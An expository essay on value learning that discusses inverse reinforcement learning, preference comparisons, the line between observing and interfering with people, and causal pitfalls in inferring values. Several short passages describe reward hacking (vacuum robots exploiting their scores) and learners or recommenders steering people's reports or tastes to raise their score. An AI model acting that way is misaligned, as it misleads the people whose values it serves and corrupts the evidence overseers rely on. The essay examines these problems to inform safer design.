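# Observing people versus interfering with them in value learning

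## Learning values by watching people

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value from evidence about them and act on what it learns, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. The evidence can be people's ordinary behaviour or their answers when asked to make a choice. AI safety researchers took up the idea because a capable system with a badly stated goal could do a great deal of damage. But a system that learns about people while operating among them may change what they do, say or want, and it is not obvious when gathering evidence becomes interfering with the people who provide it.

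### Why learn values instead of writing them down

For some tasks, nobody needs to learn the goal. Everyone agrees on how to score chess (one for a win, zero for a draw, minus one for a loss), and programs trained on this score now beat the best human players. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with household jobs such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which it is unclear what score a programmer should write.

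Attempts to write a reward function tend to go wrong in the same way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how the designer starts with a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the system find some easy behaviour that scores well but misses the point, adds a requirement, and tries again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* reports a real case in which a programmer rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, and the robot started driving backwards.

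Rohin Shah's forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* argues for learning the goal from data instead of writing it down. Even small errors in a written goal can have bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could use data about human behaviour to find the goal. A commenter objected that somebody still has to specify who the human is, what to do when people contradict themselves, and how behaviour bears on goals, and that a mistake there would do the same harm as a mistake in the goal. The commenter is right that something must still be specified. Learning replaces a description of good outcomes with a description of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The second description may well be easier to get roughly right, and it can be used for many tasks, but everything the system learns will depend on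 it.

### Reward functions, policies and the inverse problem

Researchers usually represent a person's values formally as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or courses of events. Armstrong and colleagues' reward function assigns one number to a complete history, the whole sequence of actions and observations. Other researchers score each step and add up the scores, often giving later steps less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly by assigning probabilities to the options. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function, and the system searches by trial and error for a policy that gets as much reward as possible.

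Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed this problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal. The inference therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume that the person either acts optimally or follows one of two noisy variants of optimal behaviour.

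A system that copies what people do, instead of learning what they value, is of little use in circumstances those people never faced. Economists met this problem independently. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Danish car taxes, which had been very high for so long that there was almost no record of how buyers behave under lower ones. The economists studying the case used car owners' purchases and trades under the existing tax to estimate what they wanted, then computed what the same people would do under taxes that Denmark had never tried. Shah also argues that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that knows what people care about might be better than they are at achieving it.

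A system that learns a person's reward function should serve it without adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people's behaviour in the morning often conveys a desire for coffee, but that nobody wants a robot to learn to want coffee for itself.

### A driver and two roads

Suppose a woman drives to work every morning and can take either the main road or the river road. The learner, meaning the AI system that does the inferring, has a record of 100 mornings, on which she took the river road 80 times and the main road 20 times. If she always took the road she liked better, the 20 mornings would make no sense. The standard remedy is a model in which she chooses noisily, taking the better road more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this model, known as Boltzmann rationality, as a common form for many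 kinds of evidence about values. With R for the reward of the river road and M for the reward of the main road, it reads:

P(river) = e^(βR) / (e^(βR) + e^(βM))

The coefficient β (beta) measures how closely a person's choices follow her rewards. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes to choose the better option almost every time.

The learner wants R and M, and what it has is the choice rates, so it must turn the formula round. The chance of the main road has the same denominator, with e^(βM) on top. Dividing one chance by the other cancels the denominators and leaves e^(β(R − M)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides then gives:

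R − M = (1/β) × ln(P(river) / P(main))

The observed rates give ln(80/20), which is about 1.39. If β is 1, the river road is worth 1.39 units more to her than the main road. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.69, because a more careful chooser needs only a slight preference to produce the same split. The learner has to get β from another source. A hundred mornings is also a small sample. The 95 per cent interval around 80 runs from about 72 to 88, so at β = 1 the difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 2.0.

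*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the inversion for any number of options. Each option's reward is the logarithm of its observed frequency, divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every option and makes the rewards add up to a fixed total. The total is arbitrary because adding ten units to the reward of both roads wouldn't change the choice rates, so only differences in reward can be recovered from the record. The calculation also requires the person to have taken each option at least once, because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

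A learner can equally well revise its estimate every morning. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the river road is one unit better and that it is one unit worse, with β at 1. She takes the river road with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each morning she takes it, the odds on the first hypothesis are multiplied by about 2.7, so three such mornings in a row raise its probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

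The formula contains two rewards, a noise coefficient and a list of roads, but no term for the learner. It therefore returns the same answer whether the record came from a roadside counter the driver never noticed or from a dashboard app that was telling her which way to go. Suppose the app recommended the river road every morning, and its recommendation influenced her as much as one unit of reward. Then only 0.39 of the 1.39 units would be her liking for the road, and without the app she would have taken it on about 60 mornings instead of 80.

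Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They show that classical inverse reinforcement learning is the right method for a robot whose human acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. They also prove that people who want the robot to learn well should not, in general, act that way. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee, for example, would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has sat too long on the hotplate than to just make coffee efficiently. Their own proposal models the person and the robot as partners in a single game, now often called an assistance game. Similarly, if the driver knew that the record would settle her route for the next ten years, she might take the river road even on a morning when she was late, to show that she likes it, and the formula would then overstate how much she does.

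The largest published application of the method also concerns roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues at Google trained a model on 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off journey time against distance, road surface and other qualities of a route. They compared the learned goal with a hand-written one, which minimised journey time plus manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The hand-written goal matched the traveller's exact route on about 43 per cent of driving trips worldwide, and the learned goal on about 50 per cent. Some of the improvement came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a stretch of road as private property because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned that the road was open from the drivers who went through.

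This is a success for learning rewards rather than writing them down, though the remaining half of the trips shows how much of people's route choice the model still doesn't account for. Barnes and colleagues expect that it learned some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences. All the trips came from people using the app's active navigation mode, so many of the drivers probably had a recommended route in front of them while they provided evidence about which routes they like.

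### Asking for comparisons, and learning while acting

Learning from comparisons uses a simpler choice than how to drive to work. A person sees two options and picks the one she prefers. The formula is the same as for the two roads, with the two options in place of the roads, and statisticians call this version the Bradley–Terry model. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a hidden reward function to their choices and then train the language model to score well on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to score either one, and that their comparisons are often more reliable than their scores.

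Asking people for comparisons already goes beyond watching them. The driver chose between roads that were there anyway, whereas an annotator chooses between two answers that a machine produced and somebody selected for her to see. Other kinds of evidence exist only because a machine is present. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the off button and letting the robot continue, so the robot can infer from being switched off that what it was about to do had a low reward.

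In offline learning, the system finishes learning the reward function before it begins to act on it. Barnes and colleagues worked this way, using a fixed sample of trips from two weeks, and their design allows the rewards to be calculated once and stored for later route requests. In online learning, the system keeps learning the reward function while acting to maximise it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a person correct a faulty reward function as soon as the system begins to exploit it, but they point out that a system whose score depends on what people tell it can raise the score by changing what they tell it. Offline learning does not entirely remove this problem if there is a second round, because the people who supply the next batch of comparisons or trips may by then have been living with the results of the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same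 point about language models, where a newly trained model can alter the distribution of later comparisons.

### The attractions of mere observation

One reason to want a learner that only watches is safety. If it wrongly concludes that the driver hates the river, the error doesn't affect her until someone uses it. Quanta Magazine reports a similar hope among alignment researchers, who worry that a goal inserted by hand could set a powerful system on a disastrous course and would prefer a machine that observes people and infers what they want. The columnist doubts that this method can cope with notions as dependent on context as kindness or truthfulness, but a watcher that learns little is still fairly harmless. Watching can still put people's privacy at risk, which is why Barnes and colleagues could not publish their trip data. The safety also lasts only until the system acts. Shah's idealised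 version sets aside practical problems that include the danger of a system choosing actions by a reward function it has not finished learning.

The other attraction of only observing is that the system does not shape the values it learns. If the learner had no hand in the driver's choices, whatever it finds in them is a fact about her, like her height. This seems to give the result an authority that it would lack if the learner had talked her into it. Armstrong and colleagues express a formal version of this ideal, in which the reward function depends on the environment alone and lies outside the system's control. Friends, advertisers and the people who built the roads all helped shape the driver's tastes, and keeping the learner out does not remove their influence. It does exclude the influence of a system that may find some of her possible values much easier to satisfy than others.

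Both attractions depend on the learner only watching from the roadside, and value learning gives it reasons to do more. The learner finds out what the driver wants so that it can plan her route, and once it does, every later trip in the record is partly a result of its own planning. Watching also doesn't always provide enough information. If she has taken the river road on all 100 mornings, the formula has no finite solution, and the learner can wait for a flood, ask her, or suggest the main road one day and see whether she takes it. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) deals with a learner that acts alongside the person it is learning about and so influences which observations it collects. Influence here means any difference the learner makes to what people do, report or value, and much of it may be welcome. Interference is influence that is objectionable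 because it spoils the evidence or wrongs the person. Waiting for the flood looks like observation, and planning her every journey does not. A useful learner must get information from people and eventually act among them, so it matters where between those two observation ends.

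## What "only observing" could mean

A designer who promises that a learner will only observe people could be promising any of five things:

- The learner sends nothing to the person. Over a stated period, none of its outputs reach her, either directly or through other people and machines.
- The learner makes no difference to the person. Her behaviour, reports and values are the same as they would have been without it, in the course of events that researchers call the baseline.
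- The learner cannot alter the answer it will learn. Whatever policy it follows, the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts that it has no power to change.
- The learner does not aim at changing the person. It never picks an action because of what the action will do to her behaviour, reports or values, though its actions may change them as a side effect.
- The learner changes the person only in legitimate ways. Any change it makes to her values comes about by means that some stated standard accepts, such as reasons openly given.

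Most of these are hard to check. Checking whether the learner makes a difference requires working out what would have happened without it. Checking whether it can alter its answer requires deciding which facts it cannot influence. That problem motivates the forum post *Reward function learning* and earlier posts by the same author on agents that manipulate their own learning. A trained system's aims are difficult to identify, and people disagree about which influence is legitimate. It seems much easier to establish whether the learner sends anything.

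### Sending nothing

*Problems with learning values from observation*, another forum post, describes an AI that learns values by observation because nobody wants to give an unaligned AI access to actuators, the parts through which a machine acts on the world. An engineer can check that an AI has no actuators by inspecting the machine. If it has a camera but no speaker, screen, motor or network connection, it sends nothing, and the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the person in front of the camera.

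The definition includes indirect routes because the learner can influence the driver without contacting her. For example, it might study film of her and print a report that only its operator reads, and the operator might then phone her to suggest a different road. If only direct messages counted, the learner would be sending her nothing, however much its reports affected her. If indirect routes also count, the learner stops merely observing as soon as anybody acts on its findings. The definition therefore also needs to specify a time period, and the most a designer can offer is a learner that sends nothing until it has finished learning.

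What a learner will do later can affect people while it is still observing them. A driver who knows that the record will settle her route for ten years has a reason to drive differently, which she wouldn't have if identical roadside counters were being used for a traffic survey.

Knowing that they are being watched can change how people act, even when nothing later depends on what they do. Suppose the driver reads a notice in her car about a camera that records her trips. The camera sends her nothing, but she may drive more slowly, skip her stop at the bakery and take the road that she thinks a sensible person would take. Her belief that someone is watching causes these changes, so a dummy camera would have the same effect, and she would drive as usual if she never noticed a real one. Such changes are usually called the Hawthorne effect, and Boge, in *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide*,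 considers the evidence for them fairly robust.

A defender of the definition could reply that the notice is itself an output, so the announced camera was sending the driver something. But the learner didn't write the notice, and the driver might have spotted the lens without it. The reply also has the awkward consequence that only secret watching is pure observation, so nobody could ask the driver's permission and still be only observing.

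An app can also send her something and still leave her alone. If it recommends the river road on a morning when she was going to take it anyway, and she takes no notice, the recommendation makes no difference.

### Six cases

The table shows how all five meanings apply to six ways of finding out which road a person prefers. The cameras are inside the driver's car and film continuously, without choosing what to record. The neutral question is "Which road do you like better?" The recommender suggests routes and records which ones the driver clicks. The letters are by someone who drove the same roads and has since died, so "the person" in that row is the writer. In the last row, the learner runs a detailed simulation of the driver and watches what the copy does.

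| Case | Sends the person nothing | Makes no difference to the person | Cannot alter its answer | Does not aim to change the person | Changes the person only legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden camera | Yes | Yes, unless she finds it | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it changes nothing |
| Announced camera | Yes, if the notice doesn't count | No, if she reacts to it | Yes, unless she reacts to what she expects the learner to do | Yes, unless it is there as a deterrent | Probably |
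| Neutral question | No | Doubtful | Only with fixed wording and timing | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender that logs clicks | No | No | No | Depends on its objective | Depends on the standard |
| Archive of old letters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it changes nothing |
| Detailed simulation | Yes | Yes | No, if the learner chooses what the copy goes through | Yes | Yes for her, unclear for the copy |

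The announced camera and the recommender both change what the driver does, but only the recommender can steer her. Her reaction to the camera distorts the answer the learner reaches. Because the learner has no choices to make, it cannot influence the direction of that distortion. The recommender chooses which routes she sees and in what order, so its choices partly determine which preferences it finds. A guarantee that the learner cannot alter its answer would therefore exclude this recommender but still allow a good deal of distortion.

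The simulation, by contrast, doesn't affect the driver, who never hears of it. But the learner may be able to decide what the copy reads, whom it meets and how long somebody argues with it about rivers. The learner could also keep running new versions until one said it hated the river road, and would then have produced that answer itself. If the copy were detailed enough to have experiences, it would be a second person, and all five questions would apply to it too.

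The neutral question fails the test of sending nothing and probably the test of making no difference, since the driver may never have compared the roads before somebody asked her to. Few people would think she had been mistreated. The recommender is harder to judge because the answer depends largely on what its developers trained it to maximise. If its score counts clicks over a year, it may score higher by making her tastes more predictable than by learning what they were.

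The hidden camera and the letters both count as "only observing" under all five meanings in the table. This seems right, or nearly so, for the letters, though their writer might have minded a stranger reading them. But it seems badly wrong to say that a hidden camera only observes. The objection to the camera is that it takes something from a person without asking, and the five meanings cover only what the learner sends to her or changes in her.

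### Clean evidence and unwronged people

People expect the boundary between observing and interfering to serve two purposes. It should keep the evidence clean, so that the learner records what the person would have done, said or valued anyway, and it should prevent the learner from doing anything to people that they could reasonably object to. A hidden camera keeps the evidence clean, but the person being filmed could reasonably object. Asking someone a question openly may change the evidence without wronging them. If somebody asks the driver, with her agreement, what she likes about the river road, she may make up a reason on the spot and believe it from then on. The evidence is then partly a product of the question, even though she has no reasonable objection to being asked.

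Telling people they are being observed protects them but tends to change what they do, so protecting people often conflicts with leaving their behavior unchanged. For example, a researcher can easily join a members-only chat room, hide who they are and watch the conversation. Florida Atlantic University's guidance on internet research (2023) treats this as deception, which its review board must find justified before the research can go ahead, even if the researcher only reads.

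People can sometimes agree in advance not to be told everything about a study. In guidance published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017), its advisory committee on research with people considers a study of restaurant tipping. Customers who phone to book a table are invited to join a study that includes an anonymous survey after the meal. Researchers randomly assign those who agree to see a suggested service charge or not, and tell them all that they will learn certain aspects of the study only at the end. The committee accepted this design. The customers have consented, and they can't adjust their answers to a purpose they don't know. The evidence is still imperfect, because they know they are in a study.

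A driver could similarly agree to a camera that runs on some days of the year without knowing which days. She would have less to object to than if the camera were hidden, and she would probably drive more naturally than if she knew it was on, though she might drive a little better all year.

Consent to deception doesn't always make the deception harmless. In another of the committee's examples, students agree to a study that withholds some of its aims and methods, then use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team always rejects them. The committee did not consider this a harmless intervention, because many of the students would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, even after learning what had really happened.

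### Observation and intervention in philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have mostly worked on the first job, keeping the evidence clean. Dudley Shapere proposed a well-known definition of direct observation in 1982, which Ahmed (2025) sets out and criticises in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*. On Shapere's account, we directly observe a thing when information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference. The receptor can be an instrument, so no person has to see anything. Shapere's example is the centre of the Sun. Particles called neutrinos travel from it to detectors on Earth almost unaltered, so we can use them to observe the centre directly. Light from the centre goes through a great many interactions on its way out, so what we learn from it is indirect.

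Shapere is concerned with interference with the signal on its way to the observer, while the worry in value learning is mostly about interference with the source, the person being observed. The announced camera meets Shapere's condition very well because light travels undisturbed from the driver to the lens, but the driver it accurately records is behaving for a camera. Shapere did not need to address this problem in his own example, because observing the Sun does not change how it burns.

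Several of Ahmed's objections carry over to value learning. Shapere has to say that the observation is over once the neutrinos hit the detector, and Ahmed replies that nobody knows anything about the Sun until after a long series of calculations and inferences. Similarly, a learner's camera records a car turning left, and the learner then uses a formula and an assumed noise coefficient to infer that the driver likes the river. Even if the learner only observed her turns, it is quite misleading to say that it only observed her preferences.

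Ahmed also asks where the receptor begins. Astronomers have proposed sending a telescope to 650 to 800 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where it could use the Sun's gravity as a lens to photograph a planet of another star. If the Sun is part of the instrument, the instrument has a part that no one can control. If it isn't, the observation is indirect, because the astronomers have to infer what the planet looks like from what the Sun has done to its light. There is a similar choice with the recommender. If its list of routes is part of the instrument, the driver's clicks are readings. If the list is part of her surroundings, the learner is altering what it measures. Both descriptions fit the same software, and a developer who wants to claim that the system only observes will prefer the first.

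Shapere calls an observation direct when there is no specific reason to doubt the conclusion. A further objection is that this makes the distinction between direct and indirect all or nothing, while doubt can be slight or serious. Influence on a person also comes in degrees, from a notice she forgets within a day to a recommender she uses for years, and a sharp line between observing and interfering will have to fall somewhere along that range.

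Ahmed briefly considers a receptor much like a value learner, a very intelligent machine that captures the signal, processes it, draws the inferences and writes the report. He finds it hard to deny that such a machine would have made an observation. He worries that its processing would be opaque to people, so it would be unclear how anyone could establish that its results were reliable.

Boge's definition is closer to what value learning needs because it concerns the thing under study and not just the signal. He defines field observation as taking data on something without controlling it by relevantly manipulating its state. An experiment does involve such control. His example of field observation is a team of biologists who studied rhinoceroses' calls and dung hormones, and who would take every precaution not to disturb the animals.

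The word "relevantly" matters a great deal when the subjects are people. Boge accepts that a survey changes the state of anyone who fills it in, but says it can still count as field observation if it finds out what state they were in beforehand. Asking the driver which road she prefers reveals an existing preference if she has favored the river road for years, but it may create one if she has never thought about it. The learner can't always tell which has happened from her answer alone. Boge's definition is reasonable, but to apply it the learner would need to know something about her values before asking.

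When people react to the data collection itself, Boge suggests concealing it, as with mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers to see how staff behave. He argues that this gives field observation an advantage over experiments, which can't be concealed in the same way because they work by manipulating their subjects. He admits that staff may notice a shopper's odd behaviour or find a hidden camera. His argument is about the quality of evidence, and the concealment he recommends is the practice that causes most trouble for the second job.

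In the theory of causation developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, an "intervention" is a change that sets one variable from outside, so that any effect on a second variable must come through the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two occur together. If an experimenter sets the dial with a randomising device, the connection disappears, which shows that the reading does not cause the storm. If she checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match, the connection remains, and her action is not an intervention in the technical sense.

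A change can also fail to qualify because it affects the outcome by a second route. In the entry's example, giving patients a drug speeds their recovery through a placebo effect, although the drug itself does nothing.

An intervention in this sense doesn't need a human cause. Suppose a flood adds ten minutes to the river road. The flood counts as an intervention because it changes the journey time independently of the driver's tastes. If she keeps taking the river road, the learner finds out, just by waiting, that she likes it enough to accept the extra ten minutes. Boge classes such natural experiments as field observation.

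There can also be influence without an intervention. Suppose the recommender moves the river road to the top of its list on sunny mornings, when the driver is more inclined to take it anyway. The recommender may well be changing her choices, but its list varies with the weather, as the experimenter's dial varied with the air pressure, so it hasn't intervened in the technical sense. The announced camera isn't a clean intervention on her choice of road either, since it may also affect her speed, stops and mood. A rule that the learner must make no interventions in Pearl and Woodward's sense would permit both. Their concept is useful for working out which causal conclusions a record supports, but it wasn't designed for deciding what a learner may do to people.

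### How US research rules draw the line

Regulators have had to draw a line between observing people and interfering with them in order to protect people from being wronged. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), section 46.102 of title 45 of the US federal regulations, defines "intervention" to cover physical procedures for gathering information, such as drawing blood, and "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment that are performed for research purposes". "Interaction" includes communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. A living person becomes a human subject if an investigator obtains information through either intervention or interaction and uses it.

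A person can also become a human subject without any contact, if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information from which somebody could readily identify her. Private information includes behaviour in a setting where she can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. A hidden camera in the driver's car would presumably fall under this clause even if it counted as neither intervention nor interaction. The regulators saw that a test based on contact would not cover the hidden camera, so they added one based on what a person can reasonably expect.

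Under the same definitions, the writer of the old letters is not a human subject because she is dead, though living people she mentions might be. A simulation of the driver could count as generating private information about her if it produced accurate details of what she does when she is alone. The department's advisory committee addressed a related question in its 2013 guidance on internet research, which HHS publishes. It advised investigators to find out whether an online avatar represents a real person whose identifiable information they would be obtaining. Computer-generated avatars with no connection to anyone's personal information do not raise the issue.

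For adults, the rules don't sharply separate watching from asking. HHS (1981) exempted most social, economic and educational research that involved people only through surveys, interviews, observation of public behaviour or existing records, because such research normally carried little or no risk of harm. HHS (2020) lists observation of public behaviour, along with interviews and tests, under research that only includes interactions. This grouping makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent harm than if it is to keep the evidence clean. An interview may be as harmless as watching people in public, but a question can change the answer in a way that unnoticed watching cannot.

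The regulators are stricter about research with children. Surveys and interviews are no longer exempt, and observation of public behaviour is exempt only if the investigators do not take part in the activities they observe. For example, a study that observes a playground game loses its exemption if the investigator joins in.

The rules also exempt "benign behavioural interventions" on adults who have agreed to them. These must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, offensive or embarrassing, and they must be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. One listed example is asking people to divide a small sum of money between themselves and someone else, a common way to find out what they value.

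In its 2017 guidance, the advisory committee explains that "brief" applies to the intervention, not to data collection, which may take longer. The intervention should last no more than a few hours on a single day. Where the two are hard to separate, the whole activity has to be brief. The committee considered a study that played music every night for two weeks to nursing-home patients who had agreed to it, and thought the music harmless but too prolonged for the exemption. A recommender that logs clicks would do much worse by this standard, because every list of routes both changes the driver's surroundings and measures her taste, and she may receive these lists for years.

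However, the rules might never apply to such a recommender. Manipulating someone's surroundings counts as an intervention only if it is done for research, which means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that studies one driver to plan her route is trying to serve a customer. Even if it changed her surroundings every morning and recorded what she did, it would probably be doing neither research nor intervention under these definitions.

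## Why watching alone does not settle what people value

Even if a hidden camera gives a learner an accurate record of everything a person does, that record may fit several incompatible accounts of what she values. This is one of the main reasons researchers who would like a learner only to watch often end up proposing that it ask questions, offer choices or run experiments.

### A smile and a brain chemical

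In the September 2016 forum post *Problems with learning values from observation*, David Scott Krueger argued that observational data do not distinguish correlation from causation, which makes it hard for an AI to learn values without intervening (setting a variable from outside). In his example, a person's happiness rises linearly with the amount of an invented chemical, Utopamine, in her brain, and she smiles only when its concentration is above three parts per million. The learner observes both the chemical and the smile and tries to predict how happy she will say she is. Krueger expects it to notice that smiling goes with happiness and wrongly conclude that smiling partly causes it.

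The example doesn't quite work as he states it. Suppose reported happiness is always twice the chemical's concentration, so that someone at 4 parts per million smiles and reports 8, while someone at 2 doesn't smile and reports 4. A learner that measures the concentration exactly and fits a regression (a weighted sum that best predicts the reports) will give the chemical a weight of two and smiling a weight of zero, because the concentration alone predicts every report perfectly.

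The learner can make this mistake when the sensor is imprecise. Suppose the sensor reads 3 but can be off by up to one part per million in either direction. The true level is then between 2 and 4, and a smile means it is in the upper half of that range. If all levels in the range are equally likely, the learner should predict a report of 7 from a smiling person and 5 from an unsmiling one. These predictions are good, and the learner goes wrong only if it concludes that smiling causes the two-point difference.

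A simpler version hides the chemical altogether. It is present half the time. When it is present, the person smiles and reports a happiness of 10, and when it is absent, she doesn't smile and reports 0. One causal model that fits this record is that the chemical causes both the smile and the happiness. Another is that the chemical causes the smile and the smile causes the happiness. The models agree about everything the learner will ever see by watching, and they disagree about what would happen if somebody controlled her face:

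| | Chemical causes happiness directly | Smile causes happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness when nobody intervenes | 5 | 5 |
| Average happiness on occasions when she smiles by herself | 10 | 10 |
| Average happiness if somebody makes her smile every time | 5 | 10 |
| Average happiness if somebody stops her smiling every time | 5 | 0 |

Forcing the smile breaks its connection with the chemical. If the chemical makes her happy, she is still happy only on the half of occasions when it is present. In a mixed model where the smile contributes 4 of the 10 points and the chemical contributes 6, forced smiling gives an average of 7. Watching her for longer doesn't help to choose among these models, since each additional day looks the same under all of them. Even an exact sensor for the chemical wouldn't help, because the chemical and the smile always occur together unless the smile is forced.

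A learner whose goal is to make someone happy needs an accurate model of what makes her happy. If it settles on the wrong model, it will concentrate on making her smile. The example therefore bears on value learning, although one commenter objected that it only concerns a causal relationship. Krueger concluded that if value learning needs experiments, somebody has to work out how to make an AI safe enough to perform them while its values are still wrong.

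### When a passive record is enough

Several commenters thought Krueger had overstated his case. One asked whether anyone who sees a hammer drive a nail into wood would call that mere correlation. Hardly anyone would, but most people have pushed, hit and dropped many things themselves, and they use the results of those earlier interventions to interpret what they see.

A more detailed reply to Krueger relies on noise. People sometimes smile when they are miserable and keep a straight face when they aren't. Suppose the person in the simple version smiles 90 per cent of the time when the chemical is present and 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. When the chemical is present but she doesn't smile, she reports 10 if the chemical causes happiness directly and 0 if the smile causes it. A learner that measures the chemical needs only a few of these occasions to reject one of the models,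 and it can get them by waiting.

However, this depends on measuring the chemical. A learner that can't measure it will find that she averages 9 when she smiles and 1 when she doesn't. Those averages are equally consistent with a hidden chemical that causes both her smiles and her 10s, and with no such chemical and smiling itself raising the chance of a 10 from one in ten to nine in ten.

The same commenter stated the general principle that if the chemical is the root cause, smiling and happiness vary independently among occasions with the same level of the chemical, while the chemical and happiness still vary together among occasions with the same amount of smiling. This pattern leaves three possible causal structures, not two as the commenter thought, even if there are no hidden causes: the chemical causes both smiling and happiness, or smiling causes the chemical, which causes happiness,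 or happiness causes the chemical, which causes smiling. As the commenter suggested, time order could then distinguish between them. If the chemical always rises before both the smile and the happiness, only the common cause remains.

Each of these steps relies on assumptions. The noise has to affect each variable separately, since a disturbance that reached both the smile and the mood would bring back the original problem. The learner has to have measured every common cause. It must also assume that when two things vary independently, the reason is that neither affects the other, not that opposite effects cancel. Time order can mislead too, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Scientists do identify causes through observation alone, but the learner can't check all of these assumptions by watching the same people for longer.

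Another commenter asked whether a preference for simple hypotheses might solve the problem, as it does elsewhere in machine learning, and whether an AI could become capable enough to be dangerous without learning to solve such problems. Simplicity doesn't help much in the smile example, because both models have two causal links among the same three things. A very capable system would no doubt understand the difference between the models better than Krueger's learner does. It would then see that it can't tell from the record which model is right, but could find out by making the person smile.

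Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out what the assumptions come to for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. They want to know what a person would prefer if she were shown any given pair of answers, although the record covers only the pairs that people actually saw. They list three conditions under which the averages in the record give the right result:

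- The preference on record for a pair is the one that the person really has when she sees that pair.
- Nothing outside the record affects both which pairs people see and which answers they prefer.
- Every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

Ordinary data collection easily violates the second condition. In one example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them because jargon suits their work. In the resulting data, people who received jargon tended to approve of it. If the data doesn't show who the experts are, the learner may start giving jargon to everybody. The person's profession has the same role here as the chemical.

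Nobody can meet the third condition literally, because there are far too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with the weaker requirement that every combination of relevant features, such as topic and tone, appears in the data. This requirement also fails if questions about work always get formal answers, because the learner then cannot tell whether people want formality or just want help with their work. They recommend targeted interventions, which here would include writing an informal answer to a question about work and asking someone what she thinks of it.

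Collecting more of the same data is not a reliable substitute for intervening. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, reports a systematic study of three robot tasks in which learners picked up the wrong causes of reward even after large numbers of comparisons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) addresses a related fault in systems that copy an expert without knowing which features of the situation she is responding to. In its remedy, the system first learns how to act under many different hypotheses about those features, then tests the hypotheses by intervening. It can put the expert in a chosen situation and see what she does or, if no expert is available, act in the environment itself. To save the expert's time, it queries her only about situations in which the remaining hypotheses disagree.

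### Means and ends

The smile example leaves unclear what produces happiness. Watching can also leave unclear what a person wants for its own sake, even when the learner knows exactly how the world works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

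The two explanations can predict exactly the same choices under the formula used earlier for the two roads, with its noise coefficient set at 1. Suppose Alice enjoys vegetables two units more than ice cream and gives no thought to her health. She will choose vegetables at about 88 lunches in 100. Now suppose she enjoys ice cream two units more, but expects vegetables to bring four units of good health later. The net difference is again two units in favour of vegetables, so she chooses them just as often. If a shop began to sell ice cream that was just as healthy, and Alice believed it was, the first explanation would still predict that she chooses vegetables at about 88 lunches in 100, while the second would predict about 12.

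Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards gets this wrong systematically. The method presents people with pairs of short episodes and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. In their model, people also consider what is likely to happen after the episode ends, as a chess player does when judging a position. When the episodes are single steps from the same starting point, they differ only in where they lead, and people judge that by everything they expect from there on. The method treats this whole judgement as reward for being in that place. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the possible places, the reward it learns is exactly the person's anticipated future reward, apart from a constant. With longer episodes, it learns a mixture of the actual reward and the anticipated future reward.

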